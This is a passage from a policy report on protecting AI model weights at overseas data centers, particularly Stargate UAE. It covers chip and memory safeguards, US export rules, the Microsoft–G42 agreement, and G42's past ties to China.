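Adding protection to existing chips might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. They doubted that existing chips were secure enough against well-resourced states, but noted that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. A lab could therefore keep its own inspectors at the partner's site.

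### Scrambling the memory

*CloakLM* describes a cheaper method that needs no new hardware. Model-serving software usually puts the weights in unbroken stretches of GPU memory, so someone who copies the raw memory can reconstruct the model. CloakLM shuffles the order of the model's layers as they load and scatters the weights across memory in two-megabyte pieces. It also fills the link between the processor and the GPU with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

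The researchers tested this on Nvidia L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory without the scrambling, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes with it. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The model answered as fast as before, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. For a one-terabyte model that would add 18 minutes, if the delay kept growing at the same rate.

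CloakLM would do little against a partner that runs the machines, because it assumes that the server's operating system and drivers are trustworthy. Anyone who controls them can look up where each piece of the model went. The researchers claim only to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret. Their simulated thief rebuilt the model by trying one order of the pieces after another. A government with months to spare might find a better method, such as matching pieces whose numbers follow similar patterns.

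### What labs say they use

Labs have said more about their plans for confidential computing than about where they use it. According to *AI Security Priorities*, OpenAI has called for extending confidential computing to AI chips, Anthropic has published a joint white paper on confidential inference, and Google DeepMind's safety framework includes confidential computing for the highest-risk models. Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring it to inference on Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS. Microsoft and Google already offered cloud customers H100s with confidential computing in 2025.

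These statements don't specify which safeguards a lab uses at a partner's site abroad, so outsiders can't tell whether the weights at Stargate UAE will have this protection.

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above, not test results. The technician has physical access to the machines but no administrator account.

| Safeguard | Status | Remote intruder | Host's technician | Host state |
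|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage, key kept abroad | Deployed | Weak once the machine has decrypted the weights | Strong against stolen drives | Strong against seized drives |
| Confidential computing with attestation | Deployed in commercial clouds; use at partners' sites unclear | Strong, apart from software flaws | Moderate; weak if the technician has help from an administrator | Weak against physical attack |
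| Certificates showing who manages a machine | Prototype tested; AMD and Intel have versions | Strong against forged reports from machines elsewhere | Weak, unless the lab signs them and inspects repaired machines | Weak |
| Outbound bandwidth limit | Deployed in early form by Anthropic | Strong at a research site; moderate at a busy public service | None against a drive carried out | None against seized machines |
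| Complete SL5 enclave | Proposed | Strong | Strong if the lab controls the doors and staff | Uncertain; can't prevent a takeover by force |
| Secure weight module | Proposed | Strong against copying, but not distillation | Probably strong | Potentially strong, but unproven |
| CloakLM's memory scrambling | Tested on small models | Moderate against an intruder on a neighboring machine | Moderate against simple memory copying | Weak |

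## What do governments and contracts now require of hosting partners?

The rules that bind hosting partners today mostly protect chips. US export law controls who may buy advanced AI chips and, since November 2026, who may rent large numbers of them abroad. It has no published category for model weights, because the Commerce Department removed the only one it had written, and it covers very little know-how. Private contracts may protect weights and know-how more thoroughly, but the companies have published almost none of their terms.

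### Who may have the chips

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad, often with conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced chips to each of G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish. US law generally keeps license terms confidential, so outsiders learn about them mainly from the companies.

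Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, also needed American approval for its Nvidia chips. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that some KAUST academics feared the university's ties with Chinese researchers could keep it from getting the chips. The main risk with a university machine is that someone who shouldn't have access uses it. No public report indicates that an AI lab's closed weights are stored on Shaheen III, so even strict conditions on the machine would offer little guidance on how to guard a lab's model.

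In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, replaced case-by-case licensing with license-free access to advanced chips for the UAE government and approved companies. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Moving Up the Country Ladder* (2026) explains that the exemption applies only when the final recipient and all the users are on the approved list.

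G42 and its subsidiaries G42 Cloud and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The American companies include OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The companies most likely to own or run the chips at Stargate UAE are therefore all approved.

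G42's approval ends in April 2027 if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Skadden gives the deadline as April 10, while Steptoe and Arnold & Porter give April 6. The deadline helps explain why G42 has discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. Washington is using access to chips to change who owns the hosting partner, which goes much further than requiring security measures.

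The exemption may also have freed G42 from the November 2025 conditions, unless the July rule or a separate agreement repeats them. US export regulations normally release a buyer from a license's conditions once the same goods no longer need a license. The July rule changed nothing for Humain, so Humain's conditions presumably still apply.

The approved list also includes the UAE's defense ministry and armed forces, so both can buy the computing power to run a stolen model without seeking US approval for each purchase.

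### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the parties are Microsoft and G42. Microsoft (2024) said they wrote it in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments, and described it as binding and as covering security, export rules and the responsible use of AI. In September 2024, Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) reported that the companies were carrying it out under both governments' oversight.

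Most of what outsiders know about the terms of Microsoft's deal with G42 comes from an interview that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave to Reuters in May 2024. G42 has to follow a "know your customer" rule, which means finding out who is using Microsoft's technology, according to the version of the interview in Atoll Times (2024). Smith also said that a second phase of the deal could include exporting model weights but had no firm timeline (The Japan Times, 2024). A senior Republican in Congress warned that such transfers could affect national security.

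The partners had therefore not yet dealt with weights, though they might later. It is unclear what G42 would have to do to receive them, or whether Microsoft would instead keep them on machines that only its own staff could log in to, which would give G42 much less access.

The agreement is stronger on enforcement. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, without going through Emirati courts. That is a better position than American Superconductor had with an arbitration body in Beijing. G42 also has business and investments outside the UAE, so Microsoft would have assets to collect from. But Microsoft would first have to discover and prove a breach, and financial penalties would not reverse the loss of a copied model.

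### G42's safeguards, in use and promised

G42 has described two sets of safeguards, but only one, the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), appears to be in use. G42 runs advanced American chips under these controls. It says the US and Emirati governments guided the RTE's development. The controls include limits on physical and network access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated systems from others.

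The second is an "assurance framework" that G42 said in February 2026 it intended to develop. It would continuously check where each American chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorized, and let regulators follow these checks. G42 also plans to track computing use cryptographically, down to the individual tokens that models process. It hopes other countries will copy the framework.

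G42's announcement does not mention model weights. Location checks would show that someone had moved a server to another country, but they would not detect someone copying weights, because the chips would stay where they are. Tracking computing use might help more. It could reveal a stolen model on G42's own machines if it recorded which model each cluster was running, but G42 has not said that its tracking would do this.

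The RTE's access controls and logs could also protect weights, at least from G42's customers and from a technician acting alone. They protect much less against G42 itself, because G42 screens the staff and keeps the logs. G42 also says only that the controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. That is a looser standard than certification by an outside assessor.

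Consultants at Alvarez & Marsal, who helped design the system, have published an account of it. Their account is useful for understanding what the controls are supposed to do, but it can't replace an independent audit.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, largely closes this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US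 government's new official term for AI.

A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose parent company is based there. It sets the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 0.3% of the computing power planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE.

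The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them. It also applies if a site starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see.

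The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This gives an American lab or cloud company a reason to buy the chips itself in those countries rather than leave that to a local partner. That would make its weights safer, because the partner would have less chance to tamper with the chips.

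The main new duty for hosting partners is to find out who their customers are and who owns them. This duty doesn't cover what a partner does with an American tenant's model weights, so a partner could turn away every Chinese customer and still copy the model.

The rule restricts chips for running models as well as for training them, so it could make a stolen copy less useful to a Chinese company, but its threshold is too high to stop the company from running one. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight needs at least 13 H100s, and in practice perhaps 16. A company renting just under the limit could therefore run more than 40 copies, which would be plenty for an intelligence agency or a research team, though not enough for a popular public service.

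### The weights category that nobody enforced

The November rule also deleted category 4E091, the only entry on the US export control list written for model weights. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of controls on chips and models. In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Industry and allied governments had protested the Diffusion Rule as a whole.

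Category 4E091 covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The bureau used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability, and no open model was known to have used that much when it wrote the category. The category excluded open models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a thief would have no reason to steal the weaker model. A closed model would therefore have dropped out of the category once an open model caught up with it.

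The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a license to send these weights to any country. The main exception was for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, which could have kept their own weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries if the site met security conditions. The bureau would normally have refused a license for anyone based elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore have kept its weights on its own machines in Abu Dhabi, but it would have needed a license to give G42 a copy, which the bureau would probably have refused.

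The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from a database of AI laws, sets out the security conditions in detail. Most of them would have addressed real weaknesses of a site abroad, but they still left gaps:

| Subject | What the site would have needed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Devices for the weights that no other organization used | The building could still belong to the partner |
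| Outgoing data | A limit on every connection through which someone could reach the weights | A drive that someone carries out |
| Building | No windows in server areas; patrols or alarms at all hours | The guards could work for the partner |
| Staff | Vetting for anyone without an escort, and a program to detect insider threats | Past work for the host state's own agencies |
| Training methods | The same high security class as the weights | What staff remember |
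| Checks | A yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor | Breaches between visits |

The condition limited each connection's outgoing data to what its purpose required, which was more practical than a single low cap. If that limit was high enough for the weights to be taken out within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface built to resist theft. For a one-terabyte model, this requirement would have applied above about 500 kilobits per second. A busy chatbot sends out hundreds of times more, so a lab could still have offered one from the site, but only through such an interface.

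The staff condition excluded people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country, but it did not exclude a former Emirati intelligence officer from a site in Abu Dhabi. The ownership checks also screened for influence from the embargoed countries. These conditions show that the bureau was trying to stop weights from passing through the host state to China, and that it largely assumed the host state would cooperate.

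The AI Diffusion Rule would also have given training methods their best legal protection. Data center companies that accepted its terms in return for easier access to chips would have needed the bureau's permission to train a model in this category outside the United States and the 18 allies. They could still have run finished models there and made limited adjustments to them. The limit on training would have kept much of a lab's know-how out of the Gulf and India.

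Without 4E091, the published US rules apparently allow a lab to send its best weights to Abu Dhabi without a weight-specific license or any of these security conditions. A lab may meet the conditions anyway, since losing its best model would hurt it more than anyone. But that would be a commercial decision, and a lab in a hurry to open a site could accept more risk than the US government would.

### Anthropic's 18 days under license

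The Commerce Department has shown that it can restrict a model without a published export control category. On June 12, 2026, it imposed an export license requirement by letter on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier and had to withdraw both models. The requirement lasted 18 days, and the models returned on July 1.

That same month, a presidential order had called for a voluntary arrangement under which labs would give the government early access to their best models, and stated that it did not require licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

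The legal basis for the letter is in dispute. US export regulations let the department notify a single company that a particular export needs a license, without changing the rules for everyone else. The department used this power in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. But Nvidia was shipping chips across a border, and most foreign users of Claude receive only its answers. The bureau had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it. Even the AI Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on using a model this way.

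The department has a stronger case for requiring a license when a lab installs a model in a place such as Abu Dhabi or Mumbai, because the weights themselves leave the United States, which looks much more like an ordinary export. A court might well accept a license requirement for weights sent to a partner's data center even if it rejected one for answers sent from California.

A letter can't retrieve those weights, but it could forbid the lab from sending a new version, moving the copy to another building or giving it to the partner. To remove the copy, the lab would have to delete it or stop releasing the decryption key. If the partner had secretly made a second copy, an order to the lab would not affect it. The US government would then have to pressure the partner, most likely by threatening its supply of chips.

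Frequent use of this power could also make theft more tempting to partners. A government that has connected its agencies to an American model could lose the service overnight because of a letter to the model's developer. That risk gives it a reason to keep its own copy, or to rely on open models that nobody can withdraw. G42 joined Nvidia's open AI alliance in July 2026, shortly after Anthropic's models returned. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but the interruption strengthened the case for open models.

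### Placing a site under another country's law

Some governments have tried to reduce the host state's legal power over a site through a "data embassy," an arrangement that places data held in one country under another country's law. In the best-known example, Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep backups of important government records in a data center there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the site without permission, as with an embassy.

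Saudi Arabia has considered extending the idea to companies. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that set out three kinds of arrangement. Two required an agreement with a foreign government. In the third, a data center company in Saudi Arabia would host foreign customers' data under the law of a designated foreign country, whose courts could issue orders about the data.

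Such a law would address one of the main ways an AI lab could lose control of its weights, an order from the host state. A local manager could legally refuse to give the police a server. An open seizure would also break a promise to another government, so the host state would risk more by attempting one.

A data embassy gives no protection against secret copying. The partner's technicians would still repair the machines, and the host state's intelligence service could still recruit one of them. The embassy's legal protection depends on the host state respecting its own law in a crisis, when the only police near the building would be local. Luxembourg and Estonia are close allies in the European Union, so their agreement has never been tested in this way. None of the published agreements on G42's chips gives Stargate UAE similar status.

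### Little of this covers know-how

| Rule or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Chips | Weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Presumably in force for Humain; unclear for G42 | Yes | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| UAE exemption, July 2026 | In force; G42's approval due to end in April 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft and G42 agreement | In operation by September 2024; full terms not public | Yes | Possible second phase | Unclear |
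| G42's RTE | In use, according to G42 | Yes | Only through general access controls | No |
| G42's assurance framework | Announced | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force | Yes | No | No |
| Category 4E091 and its security conditions | Deleted; never enforced | Covered by other parts of the same rule | Yes | Training methods only |
| Letter to a single lab | Used against Anthropic for 18 days | Possible | Yes | Unclear |
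| Data embassy | In use between governments; Saudi version drafted | Against seizure | Against seizure | No |

The broadest recent promise is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, which is meant to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Ten countries signed it, including the United States, the UAE, India, Britain and Qatar, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Saudi Arabia, where Humain is based, did not sign. Such a declaration can help governments cooperate, but it usually creates no duties that a lab could enforce against its partner.

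US export law covered the skills that CyberPoint's managers took to DarkMatter because those skills counted as defense services, which the law controls closely. Running a liquid-cooled cluster is ordinary commercial work, however, and a lab that pays a partner to do it has authorized the partner's staff to learn how. A government could hardly forbid this learning without forbidding the partnership.

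The contract between the lab and its partner could still bar the partner from hiring the lab's engineers for some years, keep the partner's staff away from certain systems, or limit the reuse of particular procedures. OpenAI and G42 have not published such terms, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 is allowed to use what its staff learn at Stargate UAE when it works on data centers in Vietnam.

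## How far does the joint-venture record apply to AI hosting?

The joint-venture record is a fair guide to how a hosting partner could gain operating expertise, but not to the risk of losing model weights. Chinese carmakers took years to learn what their foreign partners knew, while a hosting partner could have a working model as soon as someone copied the files. The ratings below are judgments about how each difference changes the risk compared with the car ventures.

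| Difference from the car ventures | Weights | Training methods | Operating expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can copy the asset whole | Raises the risk | Raises it at a training site | No change |
| The partner need not learn anything to hold it | Raises the risk | Raises it slightly | No change |
| The deal carries no duty to transfer technology | Little change | Lowers the risk | Lowers it slightly |
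| New models overtake old ones within months | Lowers the value of a single theft | Lowers the value of exact settings | Little change |
| The partner depends on American chips | Lowers the risk of open misuse | Lowers it slightly | Little change |
| Many skilled staff come from abroad | Little change | Unclear | Unclear |

### Copying instead of learning

The car study found no sign of spillovers in ventures younger than five years, and the spillovers it did find were modest. Neither finding is a reason for an AI lab to worry less about its weights. A thief can copy a model without understanding it, so theft doesn't require years of learning. A hosting partner with a usable copy also has the whole model, whereas a carmaker may learn only part of what its partner knows.

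Copying also widens the group that could benefit. A carmaker could pass on only what its own engineers had mastered, whereas a hosting partner could give a model to another company or government even if it couldn't run the model itself. The recipient would get everything the partner had. The partner's foreign ties therefore matter more for weights than they did for car engines.

The car industry's joint-venture record applies most closely to operating expertise, because people gain it through practice and take it with them when they change jobs. Learning might go faster in data centers, since a crew can finish several buildings in the time a carmaker needs to develop one new model, but nobody has measured whether it does.

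### Deals without a duty to teach

China made foreign carmakers share ownership and set up research centers with Chinese partners. The Gulf deals require much less. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares four of them. At Stargate UAE, the Emirati side mainly provides land, money and facilities. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon will run the cloud systems in the "AI Zone" it is building with Humain.

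Humain will get more practice from a separate deal with Nvidia, under which it expects to own and operate a cluster, beginning with 18,000 chips. Its staff can learn from this work without an AI lab teaching them.

Many data centers abroad have no local operator. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues studied 775 projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. A local firm that only owns the land at such a site has little chance to learn or copy much.

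Having no duty to teach its hosting partner best protects a lab's training methods, because the lab can keep them at home. It protects operating expertise less, since know-how in the car industry spread almost entirely without formal agreements. It hardly protects weights, which the lab has to bring to the site anyway.

The Gulf may also find it harder than China did to retain what its companies learn. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. People who moved to Abu Dhabi for a job can leave, and the war with Iran gives them a reason to. But the UAE's openness to foreign workers also lets G42 hire experienced people from abroad, as DarkMatter did to get CyberPoint's skills.

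The UAE may not want training methods as much as China wanted car technology. i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026) reports that the UAE wants to build the infrastructure behind the most advanced models and chips, rather than compete with the United States on them. That could change, since only a year earlier Gulf officials hoped to get enough chips for G42 and Humain to train frontier models, meaning models as capable as the best in the world.

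### Models age, and so do chips

A stolen model loses its commercial value faster than a car design does. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025, Center for a New American Security) notes that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match the stolen model after two years with about an eighth of the original computing power.

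A stolen model loses value as newer ones are released, but this protects a lab less if the partner has lasting access. An inference site receives each new model, so a thief there could copy the next one too. Some thieves also don't need the best model. An intelligence agency that wants help with hacking could use a two-year-old model as long as it was good enough for the job.

The partner's need for American chips is a stronger protection, and China's carmakers faced nothing quite like it. China could set the terms because foreign carmakers wanted access to its buyers, whereas Gulf hosts need chips whose export the United States controls. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (2025), by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, then researchers at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, calls the threat to refuse future export licenses Washington's strongest tool, because AI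 chips last only three to five years.

The threat to cut off new chips works only if someone discovers the theft. Even then it works slowly, because the chips already installed would keep running for years and G42 could run a stolen model on them.

Washington gave up some of this control when its July 2026 rule let G42 buy advanced chips without a license. Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Leber argue in Just Security that weights may now be harder to protect because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. They also warned that the rule removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers. The November rule on remote access has since closed much of that gap.

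If G42 misses its April 2027 deadline to become an American company, it can still apply to keep its approval, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). That application would be a good time for the US government to ask for security measures.

It is unclear whether the United States would ever cut the UAE off. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the agency that enforces US export controls as understaffed and underfunded. Just Security reports that the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The purchase makes a tough US response less believable, though it doesn't prove that any decision was influenced.

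The United States and its AI labs can also become dependent on host states. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over the United States because data centers are so costly to move. OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. A lab with that much business in one country might hesitate to accuse its partner of theft.

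### G42's dealings with China

G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies. Huawei, the Chinese technology group under US sanctions, supplied it with servers and other data center equipment, according to Fortune (2023). In November 2023, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials feared G42 could be a conduit for passing sensitive technology to China. The Wire China, a business news site, then found in corporate records that G42 had further ties to Chinese technology industries.

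Within weeks, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would stop buying Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times, as quoted in Fortune (2024). He also said G42 had always handled data carefully.

In January 2024, a US House committee asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. The committee alleged in its letter that G42 had links to Chinese military companies, state-owned firms and intelligence services. G42 "categorically" denied the allegations, according to SpaceWar.

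The most serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* summarizes the report. The technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew that China's military would use it, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that the missiles reportedly outrange some American ones.

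If the report is right, G42 has already passed on technology that ended up with a foreign military, which is what a lab would fear for its weights. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and nothing in it suggests that the technology belonged to an American partner. The reported transfer is a reason to distrust G42's old controls, but it is weaker evidence about what the company would do now, because it happened before G42 had much to lose by working with China.

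The CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess whether G42 could be trusted with American technology, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. Gannon examined the company's leaders, security and Chinese partnerships. Emirati officials later learned through him what Washington wanted them to change, and the operation helped to ease suspicions. This gives some reassurance, but less than an independent inspection would, because Gannon was both assessing G42 and helping it to pass.

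G42 appears to have withdrawn from Chinese hardware. Chavez reports that it removed Huawei equipment, which closes one possible route for spying on the network. Its financial separation from China is less convincing. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but they went to another investment vehicle controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

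The UAE as a whole has not stopped using Chinese technology. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still had operations there in 2025, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Lawfare noted that TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government services platform, ran on the cloud of the Chinese company Tencent. G42 could keep all its promises about suppliers and still be controlled by a man whose government has close relations with Beijing.

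### The argument over hosting abroad

Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told the AI newsletter Transformer in 2024 that he expected it to be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights" abroad. Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, agreed, partly because American agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft in other countries. They were discussing models trained abroad, but Pilz's reason applies just as well to finished weights at an inference site. Pilz also pointed out that a host with enough chips could train its own models and send them to China without stealing anything.

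Supporters of the Gulf deals think denying partners American technology is the greater danger. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called Microsoft's investment in G42 a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei. The Trump administration has argued that blanket restrictions drive allies and emerging markets to Chinese suppliers. The American Security Project, another think tank, argues that broad export controls had already given China more influence over AI in the Middle East.

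The supporters' best evidence is that G42 gave up Huawei hardware to get American technology, which a refusal to deal would probably not have achieved. They can also reply to Mahmood and Pilz that a site in the United States does not guarantee safety, since Linwei Ding took Google's data center secrets while working at Google in the United States.

Critics can answer with a point from Lawfare, which favors the deals if Washington attaches conditions. Only the United States can supply advanced chips in large numbers, because export controls hold back Chinese production. If the Gulf states have no alternative supplier, Washington could have asked for much more. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy make this complaint about the July rule, in return for which the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China.

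Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, said the change would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The Commerce Department justified the rule partly by citing the UAE's own export controls and the American export control staff stationed there. Those staff can help trace missing chips, but they have little chance of noticing that someone has copied a file.

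The supporters' case may grow stronger with time. Chavez warns that China's chips and cloud services are improving and that the opportunity to form these partnerships may be closing. A country that Washington turns away today could buy from China in a few years and have no obligations to the United States. But this is a better argument for selling chips than for sending weights, because American companies can sell chips to the UAE, or access to a model hosted in Texas, without storing their best models in Abu Dhabi.

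### Where to draw the line

Several researchers accept some hosting in the Gulf and disagree mainly about its limits. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested in 2025 that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. If Gulf companies acquired the equivalent of more than about 400,000 Nvidia H100s within two years, they would be on track to build data centers large enough to train frontier models. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first phase of Stargate UAE is below that level, at the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, and the full one-gigawatt project is about five times that level.

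Their limit mainly affects whether Gulf companies could become competitors. It is much less useful against theft, because a thief can copy a model from a small site as easily as from a large one. They also suggested sending large chip shipments to joint ventures between American companies, or to subsidiaries of the big ones, so that an American company would be answerable for the chips. That would do more to protect weights, since it would reduce the local partner's control of the machines.

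Egan would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and offer partners elsewhere less computing power than frontier training requires. This would protect training methods well, but it would not necessarily keep the best weights in those countries, because a lab can serve its newest model from a site where it does no training. Egan also wants strong cybersecurity and physical security at Gulf sites, starting from the requirements of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

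A lab could go further and serve its newest models only from its home country. Answers from another continent take a fraction of a second longer to arrive, which chatbot users would hardly notice. The bigger obstacle is that some customers, such as government agencies, want their data to stay in their own country. The lab could offer them an older model hosted locally, though some would probably go to a competitor that offered its best model there.

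Chavez places more emphasis on oversight. Microsoft and G42 have a joint compliance committee that is meant to meet every quarter, and Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design that would separate the chips and weights from the rest of the site. Their agreement seems to cover only systems that Microsoft runs. Stargate UAE, a much larger project, had no equivalent agreement as of October 2025.

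The Brookings paper, published in August 2026, asks which assets and types of work labs can place in which countries, and under what conditions. It identifies theft, local law, dependence and physical attack as the main risks, but it leaves the answer to a series of papers planned over the following nine months. None of these appears to have come out by early December.

### Power and permits at home

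Labs could avoid much of this risk by building only in the United States, if they could get enough electricity there. Transformer cited a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 gigawatts. The comparison exaggerates the American shortage, since many of those data centers would be in other countries. Local opposition is growing too. Brookings notes that some counties have stopped approving new data centers and that several states are considering similar bans.

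The UAE's speed advantage over the United States is small. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data center takes about 22 months from project approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

They also modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's lifetime value. Doubling electricity prices would cost less. At that rate, the UAE's two-month lead is worth roughly $100 million, or about 1% of the site's value. The estimates leave out early planning and land permits, so they may understate delays in the United States. A gigawatt site could also run into power shortages that a 100-megawatt one would avoid.

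The war could wipe out the UAE's lead. With a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, the same data center would earn slightly less there than in the United States. In a longer war, with a year's delay and even higher costs, the UAE would fall from first to sixth among the ten countries in the model.

If American projects took a year longer than they do now, they would be slower than projects in the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A power shortage in the United States is therefore a reason to build abroad, but not necessarily in the Gulf. Finland and Canada are NATO allies, so a lab there would have less reason to fear that its host would pass weights to China. But they would find it harder to match the investment available from the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds, which may matter more to a lab that needs investors than two months of construction time.
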